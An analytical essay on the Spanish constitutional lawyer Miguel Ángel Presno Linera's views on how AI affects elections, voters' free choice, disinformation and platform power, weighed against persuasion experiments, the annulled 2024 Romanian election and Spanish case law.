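# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera on AI, democracy, elections and freedom of expression

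## Presno Linera's work and the constitutional ideas he starts from

Miguel Ángel Presno Linera is a Spanish jurist who holds a chair of constitutional law at the University of Oviedo. He writes on electoral law, artificial intelligence and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights are those that a constitution itself guarantees, that bind the legislature and that people can enforce in court. He argues that automated systems now shape much of the political communication that reaches voters, and that they can narrow voters' freedom without anyone forbidding anything. He thinks binding legislation should address this. He does not think Spain needs new constitutional rights to do so.

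Presno Linera studied voting before he turned to AI. The legal publisher Aranzadi published his book *Código Electoral* in 2003. While he was a *profesor titular*, the rank below full professor, he wrote an article on the right to vote in Spain's regional elections, *El derecho de sufragio en los regímenes electorales autonómicos*, and lecture slides on political participation, *Los derechos de participación en asuntos públicos* (2010). The research portal of the Universidad de Oviedo also lists a 2014 book, written with Cesare Pinelli, on the crisis of representation and new forms of political participation. He turned to technology in *Premisas para la introducción del voto electrónico en la legislación electoral española* (2016), where he argued that a law may introduce electronic voting only if the vote stays universal, free, equal, direct and secret. In 2022 he still thought that neither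 electronic voting nor blockchain voting was likely to give Spain much better participation than the existing methods, despite the failings of the postal vote.

Presno Linera set out his thinking on AI in two works from 2022. The journal article *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022) examines what AI does to the general theory of rights, which covers who holds rights, whom they bind and what they protect. *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022) is a 144-page book published by Marcial Pons. Its second chapter goes through particular rights one by one, with about eight pages on expression and information and seven on elections and referendums, and its third chapter returns to the general theory. Presno Linera and five co-authors had published that theory in 2004 in a treatise on rights under the Spanish Constitution, and in 2022 he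 added its application to AI.

Reviewing the book in *Miguel Ángel Presno Linera, Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, Pérez García (2023) praises it as a manual but says it would have failed as a treatise on AI. He finds some of the opening definitions somewhat thin, notes that the catalogue of affected rights omits the right to life, and expects new legislation to replace much of the positive law the book relies on. The other review, Gulías Piñeiro's (2024) *Derechos Fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, is mostly an approving summary. Both reviewers belong to the University of Oviedo, and Gulías Piñeiro held a student post in its Department of Public Law, which also hosts Presno Linera's research project, so their praise is weak evidence of the book's reception elsewhere. Neither reviewer compares what Presno Linera writes about elections with empirical research.

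The project, on the challenges of AI for the "social and democratic state", had a grant of 45,000 euros for the three years to 31 August 2026. Its interim report, the Universidad de Oviedo's *Informe científico-técnico intermedio* (2025), lists 33 publications, thirteen of them by Presno Linera alone or with a co-author. They deal with the EU's AI legislation, social scoring, AI in policing and the courts, and VioGén, a Spanish system for preventing gender violence. None of the thirteen titles mentions elections or freedom of expression, but one of the items, his replies to a survey of seven Spanish constitutional lawyers, does discuss what AI means for elections. The survey, *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales* (Aba, Balaguer and colleagues, 2025), put the same six questions to all seven.

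### Three articles of the Constitution

Presno Linera starts from three provisions of the Spanish Constitution of 1978. Article 1.1 defines Spain as a social and democratic state under the rule of law and names four higher values of its legal order: liberty, justice, equality and political pluralism. Article 20 forbids prior censorship and protects the freedom to express ideas and opinions and, separately, the right to communicate and receive "truthful information". This does not outlaw honest mistakes. José Tudela Aranda, a parliamentary lawyer who also answered the survey by Aba and colleagues, stresses that freedom of expression covers the errors of those who inform. Article 23.1 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives freely elected in periodic elections by universal suffrage.

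Presno Linera reads the democratic state of article 1.1 as more than a set of procedures. He connects it with article 9.2, which requires public authorities to make liberty and equality real and to help all citizens participate in political life. He therefore treats participation as both a right and an instruction to the state. He concludes that AI must respect political pluralism and also help promote it, by making it easier to take part in elections, online campaigns and debate with representatives. He also wants measures that secure a minimum of equality between competitors and make campaign spending, messages and the algorithms behind digital advertising transparent.

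### The two dimensions of a right

A distinction that Spanish lawyers took from Germany helps explain why he addresses such demands to the state. In the Lüth case, a civil court had ordered a man to stop calling for a boycott of a film. The dispute was between private parties, but in 1958 the German Federal Constitutional Court held that free speech still mattered to the case. It reasoned that fundamental rights are both claims of individuals against the state and objective norms whose effect "radiates" through the whole legal order, into lawmaking, the work of the executive and the judgments of ordinary courts. The Spanish Constitutional Court adopted this double view in one of its first decisions, judgment 25/1981.

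The subjective dimension of a right is what the individual can claim. The objective dimension is the state's duty to protect and promote the right, which goes beyond any individual's claim. Presno Linera describes this duty as a mandate to optimise the protected freedom. It requires whoever exercises public power to refrain from acts contrary to the right and to protect it when it is at risk.

His main thesis about AI and rights theory is that AI leaves the first dimension essentially unchanged, at least with present technology, but transforms the second. A citizen's right to speak or vote is the same as before, and AI may even give people better ways to use it. But AI changes how much the state has to do to keep that right effective.

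His example is a provision on political parties' collection of personal data about people's political opinions, which the Spanish parliament added to the LOREG, the general electoral law, in 2018. The provision required "adequate guarantees" but did not specify them, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in judgment 76/2019. The Court found three separate violations of the right to data protection, all caused by omissions in the statute, and held that only the legislature could supply the missing rules. So a parliament can infringe a fundamental right by legislating too little. The case supports his thesis well, because the Court faulted the lawmaker for failing to guard against what parties might do with the data.

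### Rights as a "guarantee of the possible"

Presno Linera separates a right's object, meaning what it guarantees, from its content, meaning the legal powers the holder can use to defend it. Sometimes the object is a prohibition on the state, such as the rule against entering a home without authority. In other cases it is an area of life or a type of conduct within which the holder may choose. Freedom of expression, for example, protects whatever conduct the holder chooses for putting an idea or opinion into the world. He therefore calls such a right a "guarantee of possibilities". In his reply to the survey by Aba and colleagues, he uses the phrase "guarantee of the possible" and writes that automated selection and finely targeted messages reduce this guarantee.

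Suppose, for example, that eight parties stand in an election, and a voter who follows the campaign only on her phone sees material from two of them because a ranking system predicts that she will not click on the rest. All eight parties are legally free to publish their programmes, and she is legally free to read them. In practice, however, she is choosing between two parties, and she may not know it.

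The example is not Presno Linera's own, but his 2022 article describes a similar case in data protection. People consent to share two or three facts about themselves that seem trivial. Combined with a much larger body of data, these facts yield new information that nobody could have foreseen when they agreed. He concludes that people who are unaware of such processing and cannot see, correct or delete the results no longer have any power over their data, and that no real fundamental right protects it. This can happen while the right is still in the statute book.

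The idea is attractive, but he leaves a difficulty unresolved. The 2022 definition requires the holder's choice to be free from conditioning by *public* power, but by 2025 the systems that do the narrowing belong largely to private companies. The objective dimension closes part of this gap, because it obliges the state to protect the right against dangers from other sources. Whether the right binds the companies themselves is a separate question. Newspaper editors also leave things out, yet nobody thinks a reader's rights shrink with every article an editor rejects. The idea therefore needs a threshold, which he does not set. He might find one in the data example, where the loss is serious because the person neither knows of the selection nor can do anything about it.

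### Why law and not only ethics

Presno Linera writes that the main challenge is to subject the development and use of AI to legal rules, not just ethical ones. Pérez García singles out this requirement as the book's remedy for the dangers it describes.

He illustrates the point with two charters. On 14 July 2021 the Spanish government completed a Charter of Digital Rights. According to its preliminary remarks, it has no normative character and does not try to create new fundamental rights; it describes how existing ones apply in digital settings and suggests principles and policies. Presno Linera calls it a text without any legal value. Portugal had enacted its Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Age two months earlier, as Law 27/2021 of 17 May. Under article 9 of that law, anyone who uses algorithms to make decisions that significantly affect people must inform those people, and the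 decisions must be open to appeal and audit. The Spanish charter, though well drafted, only states good intentions, while a Portuguese citizen can invoke article 9 in a dispute.

The contrast rests first on the rule of law, which requires that power be exercised under legal norms. In Spain, rules that touch the core of a fundamental right need an organic law, which the lower house must pass by an absolute majority. Courts must be able to review what the administration does with AI, but they cannot annul a decision for breaching an ethical guideline. He also appeals to the precautionary principle, which allows regulation once a potentially dangerous effect has been identified, even if science cannot yet measure the risk. He finds this principle in article 18 of the Constitution, which since 1978 has ordered the legislature to limit the use of computing to protect citizens' privacy and the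 full exercise of their rights. He does not argue for regulating everything, and he cites with approval the European Parliament's view that the strictness of the rules should match the risk of the particular use.

In 2022 he listed many matters that still lacked real legal rules, including algorithmic transparency, protection against bias, liability, appeals against automated decisions and a national supervisory authority. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has since covered part of this list.

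Two of his colleagues complicate the contrast between the two charters in their replies to Aba et al. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, of the University of Valencia, credits the Spanish charter with influencing later declarations in the EU and Latin America. He also recalls that Spain already had "digital rights" in a binding statute, Organic Law 3/2018, and that they had little tangible effect because nobody wrote concrete rules to implement them. Francisco Balaguer Callejón, of Granada, adds that even a charter with legal force ranks only as legislation and cannot alter constitutional rights. These points weaken Presno Linera's argument but do not refute it, since citizens still need binding rights to have something to enforce, even if those rights achieve little without authorities, procedures and sanctions.

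### Does AI call for new rights?

The third question of the survey was whether AI changes how lawyers conceive of fundamental rights. Presno Linera expects no substantial change in their object or content at the constitutional level. At most, a statute might have to exclude some option that a right would otherwise cover. He imagines a candidate for a public post who has artificially enhanced her memory and concentration. Unless everyone could have the same enhancements, the law might need to restrict her access, because the Constitution guarantees entry to public office on equal terms. He repeats that the real change is in the objective dimension of rights. The three tasks he derives from it are assessing the impact of high-risk systems on rights before anyone uses them, teaching the public how AI works and its risks, and reforming the statutes that regulate particular rights, including political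 participation.

The fourth question is whether the Constitution needs a new right. He answers no, "at least for the moment", because the existing provisions are abstract and open enough. He tests this on "neurorights", proposed protections for the brain and mind against technological interference, which Chile wrote in part into its constitution in 2021. He argues that mental privacy already falls under privacy and data protection (article 18). Personal identity falls under physical and moral integrity and freedom of thought (articles 15 and 16). Free will falls under the free development of personality (article 10.1), which in turn informs freedom of expression and political participation. Protection from bias and fair access to mental enhancement are both matters of non-discrimination (article 14).

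He was less definite in 2022. In his article of that year, he accepted that the digital revolution might make constitutional changes necessary and saw neurorights as the first sign of this. Gulías Piñeiro read the book as leaving open the possibility of new rights. By 2025, Presno Linera had nearly ruled them out.

Most of the respondents to Aba and colleagues lean the same way, but they differ on points that matter for elections. Cotino agrees about neurorights but thinks the traditional idea of a right, as one person's claim against interference, is inadequate for harms to whole communities, which he compares to environmental damage. Tudela goes further and thinks that protecting the old freedoms will require recognizing new ones. Mario Hernández Ramos, of the Complutense University of Madrid, sees no need for new substantive rights, but he would consider letting people go to court when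 an AI system impairs their individual autonomy. He is thinking especially of politics, where technology can keep citizens from freely forming an opinion. Under Presno Linera's scheme, the legislature has a duty to protect those citizens. It is less clear what they could do themselves, before the legislature acts, about a message or ranking that influenced their vote without their knowledge.

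## AI in election campaigns and the voter's free choice

Presno Linera's fullest statement on elections is his answer to the second question in the survey by Aba and colleagues, which asked what AI does to the rights involved in democratic processes. Set out in steps, his argument about the voter runs like this:

1. Elections and referendums have always absorbed the technology of their time, in campaigning, voting and counting, and electoral law has adapted. Brazil votes electronically, and Estonians can vote remotely.
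2. AI is more a "revolution" than a modernisation, above all because political communication has become algorithmic. Automated systems now largely decide what a political message contains, who sees it and how far it travels.
3. With these systems, campaigns reach voters with personalised messages on a scale and with an effect not achieved before.
4. The closer the contest, the more decisive this effect can be.
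5. AI therefore reduces the "guarantee of the possible". Voters keep the right to choose but may choose from less than is really on offer.

Nobody seriously disputes that campaigns absorb new technology. The other steps need more support than his short answer gives them.

### What makes a campaign algorithmic

Presno Linera relies here on a book by Rafael Rubio, Frederico Franco Alvim and Vitor de Andrade Monteiro. Rubio (2025) condenses the book in *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las campañas electorales* and divides the history of campaigns into four stages. Candidates first relied on rallies and the local press, then on radio and television, and from the 1980s on computers that sorted voters into segments, and AI begins the fourth stage. Rubio argues that campaigns have so far kept a human character, whatever channel they used, and that automation threatens this.

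One example of this change is microtargeting, in which campaigns send different political messages to small groups or individuals selected using data about them. A campaign collects data on people's behaviour, online and off, and uses it to predict what each person believes or fears. It fits a message to that profile, monitors the response and adjusts the next message. Rubio describes this as a circular process in which the system's profile of the individual keeps improving. Consultants used to do some of this by hand, but they could not write a separate message for every voter.

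Whether this amounts to a revolution is partly a matter of judgment. Rubio's own chronology of American presidential campaigns lists a new technique for almost every election, including social networks in 2008, microtargeting in 2012 and AI in 2024, and he notes that such practices soon become normal. José Tudela, answering the same question in the survey, thinks AI mostly multiplies the influence social networks already had.

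Presno Linera acknowledges that AI can tailor messages carefully and make campaigns cheaper. Mario Hernández Ramos goes further on tailored messages, writing that they can give citizens information closer to their interests and help representatives find out what people need, though the same tools can also misinform. In the preface to Rubio, Alvim and Monteiro's *Inteligencia artificial y campañas electorales algorítmicas* (2024), the election observer Gerardo de Icaza recalls that Imran Khan's party in Pakistan used AI to give voice and image to its jailed leader's words. In Paraguay, where the presidential candidates held no debate, a civic group fed their programmes to ChatGPT and staged a fictional debate with cartoons. Both cases gave voters more to choose from. Lower costs should help small parties, but they also help anyone who wants to deceive.

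Presno Linera takes his list of abuses from the three authors' catalogue of "antisocial" uses of AI. It includes the manipulation of events, faked movements of support or rejection, disinformation campaigns (false or misleading content spread to deceive) run from inside or outside the country, manipulated poll results, computer sabotage, and the automated mass distribution of harmful content. Rubio groups the consequences under five headings: distortion of reality, interference with the freedom of the vote, polarisation, harassment of candidates, and unequal access to the public's attention.

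Some of this has already happened. Hours before polls opened in Slovakia in 2023, a deepfake (a recording fabricated with AI) appeared to capture a party leader admitting to buying votes. In the United States, calls with a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. But Rubio, Alvim and Monteiro present their book as a risk analysis, and say that many of the dangers may never materialise. The book is a good guide to what authorities should watch for, but contains little evidence on how often such incidents happen or how many votes they change.

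### Why a close contest matters

A small shift in votes can decide a close contest. If a targeted campaign in a hypothetical two-candidate election persuaded 10,000 of one million voters, or 1%, to switch from A to B, A would lose 10,000 votes and B would gain 10,000, so A's lead would shrink by 20,000.

| Invented contest | Before | After 10,000 switch | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A 505,000, B 495,000 | A 495,000, B 505,000 | changes from A to B |
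| Wide | A 560,000, B 440,000 | A 550,000, B 450,000 | remains A |

The result changes only if twice the number of switchers exceeds the original lead. If the campaign only persuades A's supporters to stay at home, A loses one vote for each, so the campaign needs twice as many of them. The net number matters in both cases, so if A's campaign uses the same tools equally well, the two efforts may cancel out.

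Presno Linera is right that the closeness of a race affects whether AI can change who governs. But he does not separate this from his conclusion about the narrowing of voters' choice, which depends on how the messages affect the people who receive them, not on how close the race is. Bad weather or a bad debate can also swing a close race, yet nobody says that rain on polling day takes away voters' freedom. And someone deceived by a campaign loses as much freedom in a landslide as in a tie.

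### Do personalised messages persuade?

Presno Linera cites no experiment on this. The experiments published in 2025 confirm that AI can persuade voters, but they cast doubt on whether personalisation is the reason.

The best support for Presno Linera comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In some debates the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Where human and machine were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without them, it had no statistically significant advantage over people.

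*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger project of three experiments, in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Unlike in the debates, personalising the arguments made little difference, adding less than one percentage point on average. This result deserves more weight than the one from the debates because the project had some 85 times as many participants and covered a far wider range of issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and choosing the right instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The persuasive models worked mainly by including many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

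In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested chatbots during real campaigns. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), opposing voters shifted by about ten points.

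These are large effects for political persuasion, and the models have improved since. But a shift on a scale of support may not change a vote, and the participants had agreed to a conversation. A campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of a million voters talk to it and 4% of those switch sides. Those 2,000 switches would cut the opponent's lead by 4,000, which would not be enough to change the result even in the narrow contest above.

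The evidence supports Presno Linera's worry but points to a different source of influence. He stresses messages aimed at the individual, whereas the experiments suggest that an AI system's capacity to keep arguing fluently, even with inaccurate claims, may matter more than its access to the voter's profile. Rules that cover only the use of personal data would miss much of this influence.

Shifts measured in the laboratory do not establish that AI has decided an election either. Lorenzo Cotino writes in the survey that nobody has yet proved with complete reliability that disinformation campaigns, with or without AI, determined any particular result. Rubio, on whose work Presno Linera draws, argues that it is hard to measure how these practices affect voters and risky to assert flatly that they alter results. He sees the damage in the loss of trust instead.

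### Filter bubbles

A filter bubble forms when automated selection shows people mainly information that fits their existing views. Francisco Balaguer explains in the survey that platforms might produce filter bubbles because they want the whole population as their public. A newspaper can have an editorial line because it does not need every reader, but a social network uses algorithms to give each user content consistent with their history, and public opinion fragments as a result.

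Presno Linera takes his account of the danger from a Council of Europe study on algorithms and human rights, which he dates to 2018. He repeats its warning that bubbles could have crucial effects in elections and referendums, and its caveat that their impact on political opinion is hard to determine precisely. He presents bubbles as a risk rather than a proven cause of how anyone voted.

Recent experiments justify the caution. Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site like YouTube and altered its recommendations so that some users saw a balanced selection and others a politically slanted one. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found no consistent effect on people's policy views. The exposure was short, however, and a filter bubble that forms over years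 could have different effects.

Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, followed almost 5,000 American users of X for seven weeks in 2023. When the researchers switched users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, those users moved towards conservative positions on several issues, and their policy priorities shifted by roughly five percentage points. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. Neither change affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

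The X experiment detected a tilt in one direction, whereas bubbles are supposed to enclose people in the views they already hold. The tilt may be stronger evidence for Presno Linera's conclusion. If a ranking system promotes some political content and demotes the rest, it changes what voters are likely to consider, whatever they believed at the start.

### The Romanian election of 2024

Presno Linera's one practical example comes from Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu came first in the first round of the presidential election with 22.94% of the vote, over two million votes, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. He was an independent whose support in the polls had averaged about 5%, according to the Polish think tank OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right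 liberal, in a run-off on 8 December.

On 2 December the Constitutional Court declined to annul the first round. Two days later the authorities declassified notes from the intelligence services and other security bodies. According to a summary by the investigative outlet VSquare, the notes described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote, each with its own internet address to avoid looking like a network, and 797 dormant accounts that the operation had revived. Besides fake accounts that liked, shared and commented, VSquare describes paid influencers and real activists coordinated through Telegram and Discord.

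The judges then took up the matter on their own initiative. Presno Linera writes that they annulled the first round on 5 December. The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) is dated 6 December, and in it the judges unanimously annulled the entire electoral process, including run-off votes already cast. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), a legal analysis from the following day, calls the decision extreme and deeply concerning. Lasconi, who might have won the run-off, called it "trampling on democracy".

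The judges gave three main reasons. First, they found that one candidate had been promoted aggressively through the abuse of platform algorithms, using campaign material without the legally required labels, and that this had distorted the voters' will. Second, his greater online exposure had proportionally reduced that of his rivals, which damaged equality of opportunity. Third, he had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence notes and the evident size of his campaign. The judges did not name any candidate, platform or foreign state.

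The judges held that the state has a positive responsibility to prevent unjustified interference in elections, which resembles the duty Presno Linera derives from the objective dimension of rights. Their point about exposure also resembles his idea of a narrowing of the possible, since voters could still have looked up the other candidates but were less likely to come across them. Yet the judges did not measure the loss of exposure or estimate how many votes any candidate lost because of it.

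Romania voted again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing (DFRLab, *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections*, 2025). In the second round on 18 May, the centrist Nicușor Dan beat the nationalist George Simion with 54% of the vote.

In March 2025 police arrested Bogdan Peșchir, an alleged sponsor of the TikTok campaign, whom prosecutors have charged with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. In September the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, blamed a Russian hybrid operation that used bots (automated accounts) and trolls, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). The network included more than 2,000 Facebook pages and over 20,000 automated TikTok accounts, according to Radio Generation's *Former Romanian presidential hopeful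 charged with coup attempt*. Marica, in *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*, reports that prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial for complicity in an attempted coup. He denies wrongdoing. These are prosecutors' allegations, made months after the annulment, so they cannot make up for evidence the judges lacked in December 2024.

Romanians still disagree about the grounds for the annulment. On 23 November 2026, Simion's party, AUR, presented a report of over 400 pages attacking it (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Four days later, President Dan said that the election was annulled because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). The text of the ruling supports him on Russia, contrary to many news accounts. But spending was only one of the grounds, and Dan's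 account omits the role of algorithms.

The ruling mentions AI among the things the intelligence notes alleged and in a general requirement that candidates use it transparently. The judges did not identify any AI system or say what it did. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, an English summary, reports a finding that improper use of AI seriously affected the election, a stronger claim than the ruling makes. Ilie (2026), in *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*, reports that by November 2026 Simina Tănăsescu, one of the nine judges and now the court's president, was saying that the decision had alerted the world to the risks of digital technology and AI.

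If the allegations are true, the AI that mattered most was probably TikTok's own recommendation system, which outsiders had learned to exploit with fake accounts, coordinated volunteers and money. This fits Presno Linera's concept of algorithmic political communication. The ruling describes one candidate becoming visible to a great many people, rather than different voters receiving different messages, so the case is not evidence for microtargeting. Georgescu's rise from 5% to almost 23% does not measure the campaign's effect either, since the polls may have missed his supporters.

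Presno Linera cautiously puts the TikTok allegations in the conditional and offers the Romanian case as an example of AI's capacity to affect elections, "at least in theory". The case does not refute Cotino's remark that nobody has reliably shown disinformation to decide an election, because the judges annulled the vote without determining who would have won it otherwise.

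## Freedom of expression, disinformation and the power of platforms

In his reply to Aba and colleagues, Presno Linera writes that automated selection narrows choice outside elections too, affecting freedom of expression, freedom of information and ideological freedom. A ranking system that hides six of eight parties from a voter during a campaign can just as easily hide one side of a debate about housing from her the following year.

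According to Gulías Piñeiro's review, Presno Linera argues in his book that AI makes it easier to speak and to publish and find news, but that an algorithm may also decide what people see without their noticing. In his 2022 article, he warns that platforms hold enough personal data to identify and classify people who call or attend protests. He adds that the authorities could, in theory, use algorithms to predict unrest and detain people before they gather.

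Private companies do most of this selecting, so much of what follows depends on whether the Constitution applies to them directly or only to the state, which must then regulate them.

### Do fundamental rights bind platforms?

If rights bind only the state, a user has at most a contractual complaint when a platform removes their post, and any further protection must come from legislation. If rights bind companies exactly as they bind the state, a platform cannot remove a lawful opinion, just as a ministry cannot.

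Presno Linera accepts neither position. He holds that private parties are bound too, because Article 9.1 of the Constitution subjects citizens as well as public authorities to its rules. He leaves open whether rights bind them directly or through legislation and the courts, whether they must act or merely refrain from harm, and how far the obligation goes. He thinks the answers depend on the legal relationship between the parties. He gives examples from employment law, under which an employer who uses AI must tell the workers, and consumer law, under which a company must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI device.

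Later in the article he writes that the holder of a freedom can assert it against interference by the state or by third parties. This partly repairs his definition of a freedom, which mentions only public power. But he does not explain when a company's conduct counts as interference.

Presno Linera connects only one set of platform rules with expression and information, the proposal for the EU's Digital Markets Act. This competition law would oblige "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to very large numbers of users, to let people uninstall preinstalled apps and switch to other services. Such rules make it easier to leave a platform but do little to help users who want to stay on it to be heard.

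Neither this article nor his survey answers on democracy and rights theory contain a developed position on content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or keep what users post, so any implications for moderation have to be inferred from his theory. If the obligation depends on the relationship, the size of the platform should matter a lot. When a gardening forum deletes political posts, its members still have plenty of other places to write, which isn't true when a network where half the electorate follows the news deletes them.

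Sáenz Royo (2025), a constitutional lawyer at the University of Zaragoza, explains in *La formación de la opinión pública libre y las grandes plataformas digitales* that Spanish courts have given conflicting answers. In 2020 a provincial court in the Balearic Islands upheld Twitter's suspension of a user who had repeatedly posted homophobic comments. It reasoned that he had lost only one privately owned channel and still had his freedom of expression, since he could write elsewhere on the internet. But in 2024 the Constitutional Court held that a private association with a "privileged" or "dominant" position in economic, cultural, social or professional life may not exclude women. Sáenz Royo wants to apply the same reasoning to platforms that dominate public debate. Her analogy fits Presno Linera's criterion well, although excluding people for their sex is a different wrong from excluding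 them for what they have posted.

### When Twitter suspended a party

Shortly before the campaign for the February 2021 Catalan election, the far-right party Vox tweeted that people of mostly North African origin made up about 0.2% of the population and were responsible for 93% of crime reports. The figures were inaccurate, according to JURIST's *Spain Supreme Court confirms temporary ban on far-right party Twitter account* (2022). Twitter treated the tweet as incitement to hatred and suspended Vox's account for eight days of the campaign.

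Vox complained about the suspension to the Central Electoral Board, which supervises Spanish elections. The Board replied that Twitter's relationship with its users is private but can affect an election, so the principles of political pluralism, transparency, objectivity and equality still apply. It found the suspension reasonable and not discriminatory. It also warned that networks make such decisions without hearing the user, and that a campaign is too short for anyone to get protection from a court. The Board said it could intervene only in extreme cases until parliament legislated. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in judgment 246/2022.

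Presno Linera and Sáenz Royo quote different parts of this judgment. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Presno Linera quotes the Court's remark that the rules on the electoral authorities' power of control are unsatisfactory and too few, to show that the legislature needs to do more. Sáenz Royo quotes a passage on how little the law covers the "censoring power" that networks reserve for themselves by contract. The Court's complaint covers both problems, and a better-equipped electoral board would not by itself settle which posts Twitter may remove.

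An earlier complaint shows how limited the Board's means were. In 2019 the left-wing party Podemos complained about restrictions on its use of WhatsApp and Facebook. According to UNED's teaching slides *Digitalizacion desinformacion noticias falsas y garantias del derecho de participacion politica* (2025), Facebook's Spanish office referred the Board to its Irish office, which sent a report. The Board then closed the case, attributing the Facebook problem to the method of payment and the WhatsApp problem to a breach of the service's internal code.

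### An error, a lie and a network of fake accounts

People use the word disinformation for very different conduct, and article 20 does not treat it all alike.

Suppose a reporter writes that a candidate is under criminal investigation, relying on a court official who has confused the candidate with someone of the same name. The report is false, but article 20 protects honest mistakes by people who made a reasonable effort to check, so the state may not punish her. It can give the candidate a right of reply. Since 1984, Spain has let people who consider a report about them inaccurate and harmful require the outlet to publish their version. As Sáenz Royo points out, this procedure does not settle which version is true. A platform could attach the correction to the story, so if rights bind platforms at all, suspending the reporter would be hard to justify.

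Suppose a citizen posts that the government has secretly decided to abolish pensions, knowing he has made it up. He cannot claim to be giving truthful information, but it does not follow that officials may delete the post just because it is false. The Constitutional Court has held that public authorities may not control or select the mere circulation of ideas, and Sáenz Royo takes this to include false ideas. The state needs a further legal ground, such as damage to someone's honour or a hate crime.

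Those limits apply during campaigns too. In *Sentencia 100/2025, de 28 de abril de 2025* (2025), the Tribunal Constitucional considered campaign statements about a former mayor of Oviedo who had left front-line politics. It found the statements unjustified and disproportionate, so freedom of expression did not protect the speaker from liability. A platform can restrict more speech than the state can. For example, it can delete the pensions story under its own published rules, even if no court has found the story unlawful.

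Finally, suppose a company invents 5,000 people and has them all post the pensions story. Presno Linera holds that robots cannot have fundamental rights under the present Spanish Constitution, so the invented people seem to have no freedom of expression. The company does, but that freedom does not obviously include posing as a crowd. The state can therefore prohibit the deception about who is speaking, and a platform can close the accounts, without judging any opinion. It is hard to tell such networks from networks of real supporters, who also coordinate as part of ordinary politics, and the alleged operation in Romania mixed the two.

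### Who decides what is false?

In his reply to Aba and colleagues, José Tudela raises the main objection to fighting disinformation, which is that somebody has to decide what is true and what is a hoax, and whoever does so gains power over public debate. He worries that calling something a *bulo* (hoax) has become a popular way to discredit opponents. He thinks the worst outcome for democracy would be a serious loss of free expression, even if the intentions were good. He accepts that fighting disinformation is necessary, but would apply the term only to strategically organised campaigns that have a definite purpose and rest on objectively false facts.

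This definition excludes the mistaken reporter, who had no such purpose, and the lone liar, who had no organisation, but it covers the 5,000 accounts that spread the pensions story. It would not cover the same accounts if they only praised a candidate, because praise is not a false statement of fact. Similarly, the Romanian judges objected to unlabelled campaigning and the abuse of algorithms, not to false statements. Tudela's definition is a good guide to when the law may act against content, but fake accounts and hidden payment would need a separate rule that applies regardless of content.

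Lorenzo Cotino is less sure that organised falsehood deserves protection. He thinks liberal democracies may have to consider whether the Constitution should protect deliberately false content aimed at undermining the constitutional system. His suggestion makes Tudela's problem harder, because somebody would have to judge the aim of the content as well as the facts.

Francisco Balaguer, by contrast, argues that commercial recommendation systems would damage public debate even if everyone told the truth, because companies design them to keep people interacting. Besides the fragmentation already described, he blames the pressure to respond at once, and WhatsApp is his main example. Democratic decisions take time, and he thinks permanent urgency among the public helps populist movements. Better interfaces and algorithms could avoid or reduce the harm, but he says companies will not adopt them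 because they would earn less. He also argues that these companies work through private law and so are not bound by constitutional guarantees.

The experiments on filter bubbles and on X's feed only partly support Presno Linera's account of fragmentation. But his remedy largely avoids Tudela's objection, because a legislator can require a platform to offer a chronological feed, or to explain its ranking, without deciding whether any post is true. Presno Linera's idea of a narrowing of the possible likewise concerns what people get to see rather than whether it is accurate.

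### Sáenz Royo's proposals

Sáenz Royo has turned these concerns into draft legislation. She starts from the fact that the constitutional ban on prior censorship binds only public authorities. She wants parliament to extend a version of it to the largest platforms, while smaller ones could go on excluding lawful speech if they explained their rules. Her main proposals are these:

- Large platforms could not cancel or restrict an account because of the user's opinions. They would have to report possible crimes to prosecutors or a court, and could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.
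- A platform would be liable for failing to remove unlawful content only after a court had declared it unlawful, even if an appeal was still possible.
- If it did not identify an anonymous author of defamation or a hate crime, it would have to pay the damages itself.
- It would share liability when its recommendations had promoted content that a judge had found to be defamatory or a hate crime.
- Large platforms could neither censor election candidates nor apply algorithmic filtering to them.
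- Platforms would have to provide a quick way to request a rectification.

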